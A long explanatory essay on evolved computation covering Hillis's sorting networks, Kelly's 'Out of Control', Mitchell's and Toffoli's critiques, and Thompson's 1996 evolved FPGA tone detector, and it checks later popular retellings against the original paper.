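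In the chapter, Hillis responds to the worry that it would be scary to let a program fly an airplane when nobody knows how the program works. He answers that people already accept this in a human pilot, whom he describes as a program produced by a very similar method. He has "much less confidence" in the airplane itself, although many very smart engineers designed it precisely. He says that even the designers of his own Connection Machine didn't really understand how its few hundred billion active parts interacted.

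The comparison shows that people can reasonably trust something they can't explain, since no passenger knows how a pilot's brain works. But pilots learn to fly through training, not natural selection, and people trust them because they pass examinations, because other pilots have flown real aircraft for decades, and because they can say what they are doing and why. A newly evolved program would have only its record in a simulator. No single engineer may understand the whole airplane, but engineers understand its parts and how they are meant to fit together, so they can usually find the cause of a failure.

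In *The Pattern on the Stone* (1998), Hillis was more cautious about object-oriented programs, which programmers assemble from units that they specify separately. He compared writing one to throwing animals into a cage and watching what happens. He wrote that "you might think twice" about using one in a safety-critical system that flies an airplane, because the program's behaviour emerges from the interactions between its units and because the languages were relatively new. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to evolved software, whose units nobody would have specified.

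Kelly was less cautious. He predicted that nobody would understand the software that flies Hillis's plane, because it would be a spaghetti of five million strands, of which perhaps two million would be needed. "But it will work flawlessly," he wrote. Nobody had yet evolved such a program. His evidence was a network of about sixty comparators, which people can trust because they can check it completely.

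### Kelly's bargain

Kelly did see a drawback to evolution, the loss of control, and he says the title of his book, *Out of Control*, refers to it. Ray told him that part of the problem with an evolving system is that "we give up some control". In his summary of the book, Kelly recommends giving organic machines guidelines and self-governance, and accepting less than total control in return for their power.

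Kelly also reports views that don't fit well with the idea of flawless software. David Ackley, another researcher he interviewed, expected that large programs would spend 99 percent of their computing time monitoring themselves and only 1 percent on what users wanted. Ackley thought that correctness was a property of small systems, and that people would come to judge large ones by how well they responded to the unexpected. Kelly agrees, and writes that evolution dilutes precision, predictability and correctness. Shortly before this, he promises that evolution will make things "more flawless than we can". A system that recovers well from its errors may be very useful, but it isn't flawless, and the difference matters in an aircraft.

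In this part of the book, Kelly describes a lecture by Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist. A student asked Kauffman how to evolve a system that does what people want while making sure that it doesn't also do what they don't want. Kelly thinks this is a good question because people can define what they want narrowly enough to breed for it, but they often don't know what they don't want, or the list is too long to be practical. He asks how anyone could select against harmful side effects, and reports Kauffman's answer as "You can't."

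A comparator in a sorting network can only rearrange values, which leaves almost no room for side effects. An aircraft controller, however, can save fuel by flying too low, or avoid a storm in a way that makes everyone on board sick, without losing points under a score that counts only safe arrivals. So the experiment Kelly uses to show the power of evolution could not have shown him the danger Kauffman was talking about.

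Kauffman's answer is a bit too absolute. An experimenter can penalise a side effect once someone has noticed it, and parasites may help to reveal others. But the student was asking about side effects that nobody has thought of, and the penalties don't cover those.

Kelly also describes Ralph Merkle, who turned the bargain down. Merkle was working at Xerox PARC on tiny molecular machines that could copy themselves, and he told Kelly that he didn't want them to evolve. He proposed international regulations against sex for nanotechnology, since sex leads to evolution and evolution leads to trouble. Kelly replies that giving up some control is simply a trade-off. He calls it "a devil's bargain" for people who like control, and asks whether anyone has ever resisted temptation. He seems to find the bargain both worrying and irresistible, and he spends far more of the book on its attractions than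 on its dangers.

### Objections from researchers

People who were already excited about networks received the book warmly. Kelly's website quotes praise from Brian Eno, Stewart Brand, *Forbes ASAP* and *Wired*, his own magazine. Tony Durham, who interviewed him for *Times Higher Education* in June 1995, called it "a rambling 600-page brain-dump".

Melanie Mitchell (1995), who used genetic algorithms herself and directed the Adaptive Computation Program at the Santa Fe Institute, reviewed the book for *Technology Review* that October. She enjoyed Kelly's descriptions of current research and found his excitement contagious, but thought it sometimes came at the expense of accuracy and occasionally turned into hype. She did not discuss the sorting experiment in detail, but the differences between Kelly's account and Hillis's paper are good examples of what she meant.

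Mitchell objected mainly to the mystery in Kelly's account. Kelly had written of networks that convey "a power beyond understanding". Mitchell put this more plainly, saying that networks consist of many connected parts and their behaviour is generally difficult to analyse mathematically. She shared his wonder at ant colonies and brains, but she thought the goal of science was to understand the mechanisms behind them, and she found that goal "strangely left out" of his reflections. She took the lack of understanding, which Kelly had treated almost as a sign of the method's power, to mean that there was still work to do.

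Mitchell's own research later showed that some of that work was feasible. She and Pagie examined their evolved rules to find out why evolving the tests helped, while Kelly had only been able to say that arms races "turbocharged evolution".

Mitchell also worried that the excitement would backfire. Artificial intelligence researchers had predicted true thinking machines within ten years, and later there was a widespread belief that AI didn't work at all. She saw an "almost religious faith in evolution" that could do the same damage to a field she believed in. She called biologically inspired computing "promising but not proven".

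Five years later, Toffoli (2000) raised a more basic objection in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, arguing that people expect too much from artificial evolution because they misread what natural evolution achieves. Nothing in nature required the cheetah to be fast, though it looks like a brilliant answer to the problem of running fast. Its ancestors could have done well through stealth or a different metabolism, and people would then be admiring that instead. An engineer has to produce the particular thing a client wants, which natural evolution never has to do.

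To show the difficulty, Toffoli imagines using a genetic algorithm to design a camera. If the fitness function rewards only working cameras, the search has no guidance, because almost no random assembly of parts takes pictures. The function has to reward partial progress on the lens, the shutter, the film transport and the light-tight case, in a suitable order, without rewarding objects that look like cameras but don't quite work. Anyone who can write such a function already knows a lot about designing cameras, and the genetic algorithm was meant to reduce the need for that knowledge.

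Toffoli doesn't mention Hillis's networks, but they fit his argument that good designs may depend on knowledge the engineer has put in, openly or not. Sorting allows partial credit without the engineer adding any knowledge, but Hillis still supplied 32 comparators and a target length. For a program that flies an aircraft, the engineer would have to put in much more.

Toffoli also explains why arms races work so well. With a fixed fitness function, evolution tends to slow down once a population has adapted. If organisms compete with each other, each improvement raises the standard for the rest. When one tree grows taller and captures more sunlight, its descendants make the whole forest taller, and a tree then has to grow taller still to get ahead. Toffoli thinks this is close to the fastest that evolution can go. But nobody chooses the direction, so he calls the results accidental design.

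Hillis got some of that speed while keeping the goal fixed. His tests changed constantly, but they all used the same definition of "sorted", and every test case had one right answer. That works when someone can write down the goal completely and check whether it has been met with little computation. His aircraft parasites would have competed over a goal that nobody had fully written down.

Toffoli claims that genetic algorithms do no better than other methods for deliberate, long-term design. He says his argument is not empirical, and he attributes the limitation to the nature of the task, so faster computers would not help. He accepts that genetic algorithms are excellent for open-ended exploration and can save effort on smaller optimisation problems. Juille's record-setting thirteen-input sorting networks are a partial exception to Toffoli's claim, since Juille was working towards a fixed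 goal.

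## Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit, 1996

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a genetic algorithm to configure part of a real chip, scoring each configuration on what the chip did. He wanted the chip's electronics to affect the results, unlike in Hillis's work, where the comparators were steps in a program and the Connection Machine's electronics had no bearing on whether a network sorted correctly. Thompson deliberately left out the rules that engineers follow to stop a chip's physics from interfering with its logic.

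Thompson called this intrinsic hardware evolution, where "intrinsic" means that every candidate runs on real hardware and not in a simulation. He presented the experiment at a conference in 1996, and the paper appeared in the proceedings the next year. His doctoral thesis, *Hardware Evolution* (1996), was on the same approach.

### Why Thompson left out the clock

Thompson had set out the reasoning a year earlier in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, written with two Sussex colleagues, Harvey and Husbands. They argued that clocks and modules exist largely to let a designer ignore the physics and think only about 0s and 1s. A genetic algorithm that measures real circuits doesn't rely on that simplification, so it doesn't need clocks or modules.

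Thompson and his colleagues first tried evolving a circuit in simulation. They gave a genetic algorithm 100 simulated logic gates, each with a delay of between 1 and 5 nanoseconds, and scored the networks on how closely one gate's output matched a steady 1 kHz oscillation. The best network in the first random population oscillated at about 18 million cycles a second. After 40 generations, the best one produced about 4,000 spikes a second, roughly 4,500 times slower, even though no gate had a delay longer than 5 nanoseconds.

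Thompson and colleagues analysed the network and found that it used beats. Two trains of spikes with slightly different frequencies coincide only now and then. If one has 1,000,000 spikes a second and the other 1,004,000, they line up 4,000 times a second, and a gate that responds only when both spikes arrive together will produce that slower rhythm. Fast parts could therefore produce slow behaviour without a clock, and in this case people could explain roughly how.

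The simulation was slow to run, and it left out every analogue property of a chip except timing. Thompson and colleagues had also used real hardware to evolve a circuit that steered a robot away from walls using echoes from two sonars. The circuit needed only a small memory and a few flip-flops, which each store one bit. They attributed its small size partly to letting evolution set much of its timing.

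Thompson traces the idea of getting more from a few parts by letting them interact freely back at least to Grey Walter's "tortoises" of 1949, simple robots built from valves and relays. An FPGA let Thompson try the idea with a much larger choice of circuits. He would count it as a success if the result depended on odd electrical effects in the silicon.

### Two tones and a hundred cells

Thompson used a pre-release version of the Xilinx XC6216 and let the genetic algorithm configure a 10 by 10 corner of the chip, 100 of its 4,096 cells. A string of 1,800 bits described each circuit, with 18 bits per cell. A cell could send a neighbour either its own result or a signal arriving from another side, so it could act as a gate and as wiring at the same time. Thompson fixed the positions of the single input and single output beforehand and set the unused cells to a constant value.

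The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The actual frequencies were 1.042 and 10.416 kHz, which were easier to generate. Thompson chose the task as a first step towards pattern recognition and had no practical use for it, though a circuit like this could decode data sent over a telephone line as two tones.

The task is trivial with a clock, because the circuit can count the ticks between one rise of the wave and the next. A resistor and a capacitor would also make it easy, since together they take a predictable time to charge. Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds, so a signal that went once through all hundred cells would come out within half a microsecond. The 10 kHz wave stays high for about 50 microseconds and the 1 kHz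 wave for about 500. The cells would have to feed signals back to one another repeatedly to measure times that long. Thompson says many people thought it couldn't be done.

The first population consisted of 50 random strings. In each generation the program copied the best string unchanged and bred 49 new ones. It chose parents by rank, so that the best circuit had, on average, twice as many offspring as the middle one. The probability of crossover was 0.7, and each new string had 2.7 mutations on average. Over 5,000 generations the program measured about 250,000 circuits, out of more than 10⁵⁴¹ possible strings.

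### How the score worked

To test a candidate, the equipment reset the chip, loaded the 1,800 bits and played ten half-second tones, five at each frequency, in an order that changed every time. An analogue integrator, a circuit that adds up a voltage over time, monitored the output during each tone. Its reading at the end of the tone was in effect a measure of the average output voltage. Thompson combined the ten readings in this formula:

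fitness = (1/10) × | *k*₁ × *R*₁ − *k*₂ × *R*₁₀ |

Here *R*₁ is the sum of the five readings for the 1 kHz tones, and *R*₁₀ is the sum of the five for the 10 kHz tones. The constants *k*₁ = 1/30,730.746 and *k*₂ = 1/30,527.973 correct for a quirk of the integrator. The vertical bars discard any minus sign, so a circuit can go high for either tone as long as it goes low for the other. The factor of 1/10 divides by the number of tones.

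The constants appear to be one divided by the readings from a circuit that copies its input. If so, each copied tone contributes 1 to the formula before the division by ten. A tone contributes about 2 if the output stays at 5 volts, because a square wave is high only half the time, and nothing if the output stays at 0 volts. A perfect circuit then scores about 1. The axis of Thompson's fitness graph goes up to 2.00, so he may have scaled the plotted scores differently. That would not have affected the search, because selection depended only on rank.

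Thompson's scoring averaged the output voltage, so a circuit could earn partial credit, just as Hillis's networks could for sorting some of their inputs correctly. A circuit whose output was only slightly higher for one tone than for the other scored better than one that responded identically to both. Thompson had also tried a stricter test that measured only whether the output was above or below the voltage separating a logical 0 from a 1, but those experiments failed.

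Testing each candidate with ten half-second tones takes 5 seconds, so a generation of 50 takes 250 seconds, and 5,000 generations take 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks. Thompson reports two to three weeks for the whole experiment, nearly all of it spent playing tones. He was busy with another project at the time and says that the run "consumed no human time". Building the equipment and finding a score that worked had taken human time, and he acknowledges that designing such a score can be difficult.

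### Circuits that copied their input

Thompson used the constants to keep evolution from settling on circuits that merely connect their input to their output. Such a circuit can't tell the tones apart, and its average voltage should be the same for both, but the integrator gave slightly different readings for the two frequencies. When Thompson set both constants to 1, these circuits therefore earned a small score, and he found that they became "an inescapable local optimum".

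If the constants do record the readings for copied waves, the two readings differed by about 200, while a perfect circuit's would differ by about 61,000. Copying therefore scored about a third of one percent of the maximum. Selection by rank would still favor it, because the best circuit gets the same number of offspring however small its lead, and almost nothing in a random population does better than copying. A circuit that copies is probably also hard to improve in small steps, since most changes to the path from input to output would break it.

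Thompson wanted circuits that used the physics of the chip, but these circuits scored points from the physics of the measuring equipment, which fits the definition of specification gaming. He corrected for this by weighting the readings so that a circuit that only copied its input scored zero. The fault was easy to recognise because a copied wave looks just like the input on an oscilloscope.

By the printed formula, the correction created a small new anomaly. An output stuck at 5 volts should give the same reading for both tones, but the formula multiplies the two readings by different constants, leaving a difference worth about 0.007. That is less than one percent of a perfect score, but twice the share that copying earned before the correction. The best circuit in the first random population was stuck at 5 volts, although Thompson attributes its score to noise. Such circuits evidently didn't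 stop the search from progressing, because better ones soon replaced them.

### Five thousand generations

Thompson kept an oscilloscope attached to the output throughout the run and photographed the screen at intervals to record how the best circuit in the population behaved.

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Steady 5 volts | Steady 5 volts |
| 220 | Copy of the input, with a fast ripple on the high parts | Copy of the input, with the same ripple |
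| 650 | High, with occasional low pulses | Mostly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady at 5 volts | Mostly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, with strange waveforms | Mostly low, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Low, apart from rare spikes | High, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Steady 0 volts | Steady 5 volts |

So copying turned up again by generation 220, even though pure copying now scored nothing. This time a near-copy was a useful intermediate step because its output also had a ripple. The ripple was faster than the chip's gates can switch between 0 and 1, so the output only wavered slightly below its usual high voltage. Thompson doesn't say how the ripple helped, but presumably it changed the average voltage by different amounts for the two tones.

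The circuits of generation 1,100 look tidy but half finished. They gave the correct output for 1 kHz but passed the 10 kHz wave through almost unchanged. An engineer might have kept the half that worked and repaired the other, but such a circuit scores only about 0.5 by the formula. A messy circuit whose output is mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other can score more. By generation 1,400 the tidy behaviour had gone. Thompson writes that the waveforms of generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer".

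Between then and generation 2,800 the output also reversed, going low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz. This didn't lower the circuit's score, because the formula ignores the sign of the difference. Thompson thought it was good practice to leave such choices open, since a search is more likely to succeed when there are more possible solutions.

The rare spikes at generation 3,500 were not visible in the photograph, and the score was a poor way to detect them because a one-microsecond spike during a tone would change the average output voltage by only about two parts in a million. The integrator's readings were accurate to only about one part in 65,000. Thompson ran the algorithm for roughly another thousand generations after the spikes disappeared and saw no further change. He took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. On the oscilloscope, its output looked perfect and switched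 without any perceptible delay when the tone changed.

The population had become genetically similar before the scores began to rise. In the standard view of genetic algorithms this is a problem, because a varied population is supposed to explore the possibilities and then settle on the best one it finds. Thompson's colleague Inman Harvey had argued that a population of near-copies can still explore, because many mutations have no effect on the score and so can accumulate. For example, if a circuit improves only when two particular bits are both 1, and both start as 0, changing one bit doesn't affect the score but leaves the circuit one mutation away from the improvement. Harvey and Thompson (1997) analysed the run from this point of view in *Through the labyrinth evolution finds a way*.

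### Cells that mattered without being connected

The diagram of the final circuit shows many tangled feedback loops. Thompson first simplified it by removing everything that was not on a path to the output, which left about half of the cells and wires. He kept any connection that could conceivably matter, even if a gate's logical function implied that it shouldn't, because nobody knew exactly how these gates behaved in feedback loops without a clock.

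A cell can be on a path to the output without contributing anything. To find the cells that did contribute, Thompson clamped cells, fixing their outputs at constant values. A program picked a cell at random, clamped it at 0 or 1 and measured the circuit's score. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another cell, building up a large set of cells that the circuit didn't need.

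Clamping any one of certain cells in the top left corner lowered the score too little for the program to detect, even though its tests were longer than those in the evolutionary run. The program therefore clamped them all, one after another, and together the clamps made the circuit noticeably worse. Thompson had to check these cells by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes after each clamp in case it caused an occasional spike.

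Thirty-two cells were left. Some of these had no connected path to the output, so the first simplification had removed them, but clamping them made the circuit work less well. Thompson's diagram shows five such cells, shaded grey. The grey cells in the top left corner had only a small influence. Clamping one of them either added unwanted pulses to the output or slightly delayed its response when the tone changed.

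Clamping the grey cell at the bottom right severely degraded the circuit's operation, although no neighbouring cell used the result it computed. Unlike an idle cell at the edge of the circuit, this cell had two working connections passing through it. But the clamp fixed only the cell's own result and, according to the logic diagram, should not have affected the signals on those connections.

Thompson concluded that the grey cells must influence the rest of the circuit through something other than the normal wires, probably by interacting with the components next to them. One possibility he suggested was the shared power supply. A gate draws a pulse of current when it switches, which can slightly lower the voltage available to its neighbours and so alter their timing. He also suggested electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing signal in one conductor induces a small signal in a nearby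 one. He did not test either explanation in this paper, and he published a further analysis of the circuit in 1999.

Clamping showed which cells the circuit needed, but not how they distinguished the tones. It still helped substantially, because a researcher trying to explain the circuit could now ignore two thirds of the cells. The working part may be small partly because a circuit that relies on fewer cells is less likely to be damaged by mutations. Thompson had found earlier that genetic algorithms like his can favour such designs. With 2.7 mutations per string, an offspring would have about a 7% chance of avoiding mutations in the bits the circuit needed if it depended on all 1,800, and about a 42% chance if it depended only on the bits for 32 cells.

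Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would have needed significantly more silicon to solve the same problem, though he added that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers". He had no human design to compare the circuit with. The comparison also depends on what counts as the same problem, because an engineer would normally have asked for a clock.

### Heat, cold and another part of the chip

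Thompson also tried the final circuit on square waves from 0.625 to 31.25 kHz. The output stayed at 5 volts for frequencies above about 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for those below about 1.6 kHz. In between, it pulsed from one voltage to the other and spent more time at 0 as the frequency fell. The two frequencies used to test the circuit during evolution were well inside the steady ranges. Thompson suggested that this behaviour might count as generalisation, since selection had never rewarded the circuit for its response to other frequencies.

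These measurements apply at a chip temperature of 31.2 °C. During the run the temperature had varied by up to 5 °C either side of this, and the circuit worked perfectly over that 10 °C range. Thompson then tested it outside the range, heating the chip to 43.0 °C with a nearby 60-watt light bulb and cooling it to 23.5 °C by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At 43.0 °C the output for the 10 kHz wave dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. At 23.5 °C the fault was instead in the output for the 1 kHz wave, which occasionally jumped to 5 volts.

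A change in temperature shifted the circuit's whole response. Heat moved the changeover between low and high outputs to higher frequencies, and cold moved it to lower ones, until one of the test tones fell inside the unsteady region. This did not surprise Thompson, because the circuit could measure time only through the behaviour of its own components, whose delays, resistance and capacitance all vary with temperature. He said that nobody could reasonably expect it to work beyond the temperatures it had evolved in. That is fair, but a customer would expect a tone detector to keep working in a cold room.

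The other worry was that the circuit might depend on the particular piece of silicon it evolved on. No two chips have exactly the same delays, and this circuit seemed to use interactions between neighbouring parts that chip makers don't specify. Thompson tested this by loading the final population into a completely different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best in the old region scored about 7% lower in the new one. If its output was always fully high or fully low, it was wrong about 3.5% of the time, averaged over the two tones.

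But Thompson had moved all 50 circuits, and another one came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new position. He let evolution continue there, and after 100 generations the population again included a perfect circuit. At 250 seconds per generation, that is about seven hours, compared with two weeks for the original run. When he moved this new population back to the original corner, its best circuit got worse, but a different one performed perfectly.

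So the best circuit was partly tailored to its place on the chip, while the population adapted easily. That is encouraging for evolution as a method, but anyone making thousands of copies of a single design would have to test 50 circuits on every chip or continue the evolution on each one. Moving the circuit within one chip was also a milder test than moving it to another chip, which might have come from a different batch.

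To fix this, Thompson planned to score each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and run at a range of supply voltages. A circuit would need to work under all these conditions to score well, and evolution would take no longer because the chips could run at the same time. Restoring the clock would have made the circuit's timing predictable, but only by taking away the freedom Thompson wanted to explore. He hoped instead to get a circuit that still used the physics of silicon, but only in ways that every chip of that type would share. He warned that the plan might not work, because he could not expose the circuits to every combination of conditions.

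## How the circuit was retold, 1997 to 2007

Most later writers seem to have drawn on Davidson (1997), *Creatures from primordial silicon*, published in New Scientist on 15 November. Its introduction describes "a lean, mean machine that nobody understands". The article opens in the laboratory, where Thompson barks "Go!" into a microphone and a line on an oscilloscope stays at the top of the screen. When he says "Stop!", the line drops to the bottom. Davidson explains that Thompson doesn't know how the circuit does this and has no designer to ask, because the circuit never had one.

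According to Davidson, the machine had "fewer than one-tenth" of the components a human designer would have used. Thompson claimed a significant saving in silicon in his paper but gave no figure. Davidson's figure probably came from something Thompson said in conversation. In *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, an article for Discover magazine, Taubes (1998) reports Thompson as saying that a human design would need 10 to 100 times as many logic elements, or at least access to a clock. Davidson's one-tenth matches the low end of that range.

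Davidson explains that evolution could in principle have built a clock, such as a ring oscillator, a loop of cells around which a signal keeps changing from 0 to 1 and back. Thompson thought this unlikely because it would need far more than the 100 cells available. A ring slow enough to tick once per cycle of the 10 kHz wave certainly would, since with a delay of 5 nanoseconds per cell it would take nearly 10,000 cells.

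But an engineer could use a short, fast ring and count its ticks. A ring of eleven cells would tick about every 110 nanoseconds. Ten more stages, each halving the rate, would give a signal that first changes after about 56 microseconds. That is slightly longer than the 10 kHz wave stays high and much shorter than the 1 kHz wave does, so the circuit could distinguish the two. If each stage took a handful of cells, the whole detector might fit into fewer than a hundred. This is a rough sketch, and a finished design would need a wider margin for changes in temperature. It suggests that a human design might have needed two or three times as many cells as the evolved one, which would still be impressive for evolution but is far less than ten times.

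Davidson also reports Thompson's best guess about the mechanism, which was that the feedback loops made altered and delayed copies of the signal, and these interfered with the original in a way that distinguished the tones. "But really, I don't have the faintest idea how it works," Thompson added. Later writers repeated this remark but mostly left out the guess. They also left out a practical reason the circuit was hard to explain. The chip let Thompson read only digital values from inside the circuit, while the interesting behaviour was probably analogue. His colleague Paul Layzell was already building a board that would let them measure every component with analogue instruments.

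### Who would give a guarantee?

From the start, the story included doubts about using such circuits. Peter Thomson, who was evolving circuits with Julian Miller at Napier University in Edinburgh, told Davidson that he could imagine engineers in industry refusing to trust devices nobody could explain. He and Miller evolved lists of logic gates, including a multiplier that he said used far fewer resources than a human design. Their work was easier to trust than Thompson's in one respect, because anyone can test a small digital multiplier on every possible input. A multiplier for two 3-bit numbers has only 64.

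Inman Harvey, Thompson's colleague at Sussex, raised the harder case of a safety-critical part that nobody understands. He asked, "Will an expert in a white coat give a guarantee?" He also asked who could be sued if the part failed.

Pierre Marchal, who led research into new computer architectures at the Swiss Centre for Electronics and Microtechnology, said he had no problem with this. "You never test every possibility inside a microprocessor," he said, and Davidson adds that this was why a bug in Intel's Pentium chip went unnoticed for a year. Marchal also thought evolution made faults easy to deal with. Engineers could add a constraint to the fitness test and evolve a better circuit, much as the immune system adapts to a new disease. He and Harvey agreed that makers would have to test future chips exhaustively to assure their safety. If a chip worked under all likely combinations of inputs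 and conditions, it wouldn't matter how it worked inside.

Marchal is right that conventional chips reach customers without complete tests, but it still matters whether engineers understand the design, as it does with Hillis's flight software. Engineers traced the Pentium bug to missing entries in a table that the chip used for division. They could then work out which divisions it affected and correct the table without redesigning the rest of the chip. If an evolved circuit that nobody understands fails, engineers learn of one bad case but little about where the others are.

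Adding a constraint is a reasonable repair once someone has found the fault and can reproduce it on the test equipment. Thompson's results suggest this could be quick, since his population adapted to a new part of the chip in only 100 generations. But the new best circuit did worse in the old position, so the engineers would have to keep all the old tests and add the new one. They would also have to check the repaired circuit from scratch, since evolution may have changed parts unrelated to the fault. The immune system is also a worrying model for an engine controller because it often adapts to a disease after the patient has caught it.

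Exhaustive testing might well be practical for a part as simple as the tone detector. Testing every combination of ten temperatures, ten supply voltages, ten chips and ten input frequencies would take about 14 hours, with 10,000 tests at five seconds each. An engine controller, like Hillis's flight software, would have far too many combinations of sensor readings to test.

Testers also have to know which conditions to vary. Taubes reports that some of Thompson's circuits came to depend on the personal computer that ran the genetic algorithm. They somehow picked up what it was doing, and when Thompson slightly changed its program during a public demonstration, a circuit failed. Before that happened, probably no one would have thought to test the effect of software on a nearby computer.

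Marchal gave no answer in the article to Harvey's question about who could be sued. He accepted that machines might evolve beyond human reasoning, but doubted that this was a real problem, because humanity could destroy itself far more easily with a bomb. That may be true, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between engine controllers.

### A pub lunch about consciousness

Seven months after Davidson's article, Discover presented the circuit as a possible first step towards a conscious machine. Taubes had met Harvey and Thompson in a pub near the university, where Harvey explained why people hesitate to call machines conscious. He argued that human thought is mysterious, while engineers can usually reduce a machine to its circuit diagrams and programs. If an evolved robot acted as though it were conscious and nobody could analyse it, he suggested, people would find it much easier to call it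 conscious.

This is plausible as a prediction about people, but it would be a strange way to decide whether a machine is conscious, because whether anyone can explain a circuit depends partly on how hard people have tried. An engineer could work out Thompson's circuit tomorrow without changing anything about the circuit itself. Harvey seems to have been interested mainly in what people would say, and he thought only a machine's behaviour could be observed or tested.

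Over fish and chips, Thompson said, "I find myself incapable of taking part in a discussion of consciousness." He was using evolution to explore new ways of computing, and he said his work had no bearing on consciousness. He eventually agreed to discuss the idea, and said that evolving a conscious machine might be possible but would probably take "a hell of a long time", and that he didn't think anyone knew how to do it.

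To his credit, Taubes printed all this, but he still wrote that hearing Thompson describe the circuit is like hearing someone describe consciousness emerging in a primitive brain, and that people might one day look back on the work as "the glimmer of the beginning". His evidence was that 32 cells could tell two tones apart in a way that nobody had explained. That doesn't make the circuit like a brain, because many things that are nothing like brains are also hard to explain.

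Taubes was often more careful about the circuit itself than later writers were. He gives the right number of working cells and counts the unconnected ones among them. He adds a possible mechanism that Thompson's paper doesn't mention, in which cells influence each other through the silicon beneath the circuit. He describes the circuit's fragility as a problem that Thompson was trying to solve by evolving circuits on five chips at once while changing their temperature drastically. The chips came from different factories, and a few were the equivalent of factory seconds.

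### From a newspaper column to Slashdot

Gilster (2001) discussed the circuit in *Computers that improve themselves*, an American newspaper column published in April 2001. He wrote that he knew of no technology more likely to change people's relationship with computers. He said that only a third of the 100 cells seemed critical, and concluded that the circuit was more efficient than a human design "by a huge order of magnitude".

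The conclusion doesn't follow, because the share of cells that evolution left unused doesn't indicate how many a human would have needed. If Thompson had supplied 1,000 cells and the same 32 had mattered, the share in use would have fallen to about 3%, but the circuit would have been no more efficient.

Gilster also writes that the chips redesigned themselves, but an ordinary desktop computer ran the genetic algorithm and loaded each design. He then describes HAL, a machine that Star Bridge Systems had sold to NASA and that also used FPGAs. As one reader objected, HAL's way of reconfiguring its chips was completely deterministic and involved no evolution. Gilster does raise a serious question, which is whether the operators of a nuclear power plant can rely on a critical system that works well but that nobody can explain. He leaves it open and doesn't mention Marchal's answer.

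That reader was writing on Slashdot, a technology forum, where An Onymous Coward's post *Microchips That Evolve* had linked to the column. A commenter called Malor suggested that this might be the most important technology ever. He argued that every earlier tool was an elaborate version of a stick, and that however complicated it became, some expert always understood it. Now people might come to depend on tools that "NOBODY understands". He also wrote that the circuit used about a third of the components any human designer would have needed. The original figure was a third of the cells available to evolution. Malor's claim was much more modest than Davidson's tenth, but neither claim is in the paper.

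Several engineers in the thread were unimpressed. One had seen source code that stopped working when someone removed an unused variable, and said his colleagues hadn't considered this an advance. Another argued that digital design exists to make a circuit behave the same way on every reasonable copy of a chip, a consistency Thompson had given up. This is a good objection to using the circuit in a product, but not to the experiment.

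The story returned to Slashdot that December. In *Evolutionary Computing Via FPGAs*, fm6 (2001) wrote that "the scary part" was that Thompson couldn't explain exactly how the chip worked. This time some readers checked the story. One pointed out that a third is not an order of magnitude. Another found Thompson's paper and was disturbed that the circuit had no clock and seemed to depend on coupling between cells. He said he would never want to see that in one of his own chips. A third called the method "a neat hack, but not a profound result" and compared it to making electronics in the 1930s, when technicians had to adjust each copy of a circuit until it worked.

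In the same discussion, a commenter who had worked at Thinking Machines described Hillis's sorting experiment accurately and gave a rare report of trying to improve on its result. He had thought a bit more simulation was bound to beat the record, but he never managed it.

### Thirty-seven gates and magnetic flux

In 2007, Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* gave the story the form in which many people still repeat it. The article follows the same sequence of generations as Davidson's but describes the breeding more vividly. It says the finished chip used 37 of its 100 gates. Davidson had written that 32 cells were essential and that "a further five" had no connection to the output. Adding these gives 37, but Thompson's 32 already included the unconnected cells. Hacker News commenter rkagerer was still repeating the mistake in about 2025, describing a circuit of "a mere 37 logic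 gates".

The article made the human alternative look much worse too, by contrasting the 100 cells with the "hundreds of thousands" of logic blocks in a traditional sound processor. The comparison isn't useful, because such a processor can do far more than tell 1 kHz from 10 kHz. The article also says that the circuit's success rate had risen above 50% by generation 1,400. But Thompson measured average voltages and reported no success rate, and a circuit stuck at 5 volts would be right half the time anyway.

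The table compares the claims that recur in these accounts with the original paper.

| Claim | Who makes it | What Thompson reported in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| A human design would need more than ten times as many components | Davidson; Taubes gives 10 to 100 times | Significantly less silicon than a human would need, with no ratio and no human design for comparison |
| The circuit used 37 cells | Damn Interesting; rkagerer | 32 cells, including the unconnected ones |
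| The circuit stopped working when he disabled the unconnected cells | Davidson; Gilster; Damn Interesting, which says any one of them was enough | Clamping one in the top left corner had a small effect, and clamping the one at the bottom right had a severe effect |
| The unconnected cells probably acted through "magnetic flux" | Damn Interesting | Perhaps the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, neither of which he had tested |
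| It failed on other chips | Taubes; Damn Interesting says it was unreliable | He tried only another region of the same chip, where the best circuit scored about 7% lower and a different one was nearly perfect |
| It failed if the temperature changed by a few degrees | Taubes | It worked perfectly over a range of 10 °C and made occasional errors outside it |
| It could tell "go" from "stop" | Davidson; Taubes; Damn Interesting | Two tones, and no speech |

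Some of these claims may be true of later experiments. Thompson was working with several chips by the time Taubes visited, so he could easily have tried a circuit on a second chip and told Taubes that it failed. But the result isn't in the 1996 paper, and people soon remembered it as part of the original work. A commenter in fm6's thread recalled New Scientist reporting that the researchers had built a second copy with parts from the same stockroom. Davidson's article correctly says that Thompson moved the design to another part of the same chip, and it doesn't mention a second copy.

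"Magnetic flux" is a garbled version of one of Thompson's suggestions. Flux measures how much magnetic field passes through a surface, so it isn't a way for one component to influence another. A changing current in one wire can induce a voltage in a nearby wire, which is one kind of electromagnetic coupling. Davidson had mentioned this effect, along with the possibility that the cells influenced each other through capacitance. Damn Interesting chose the magnetic explanation and called it the most likely one, although no such preference appears in the paper.

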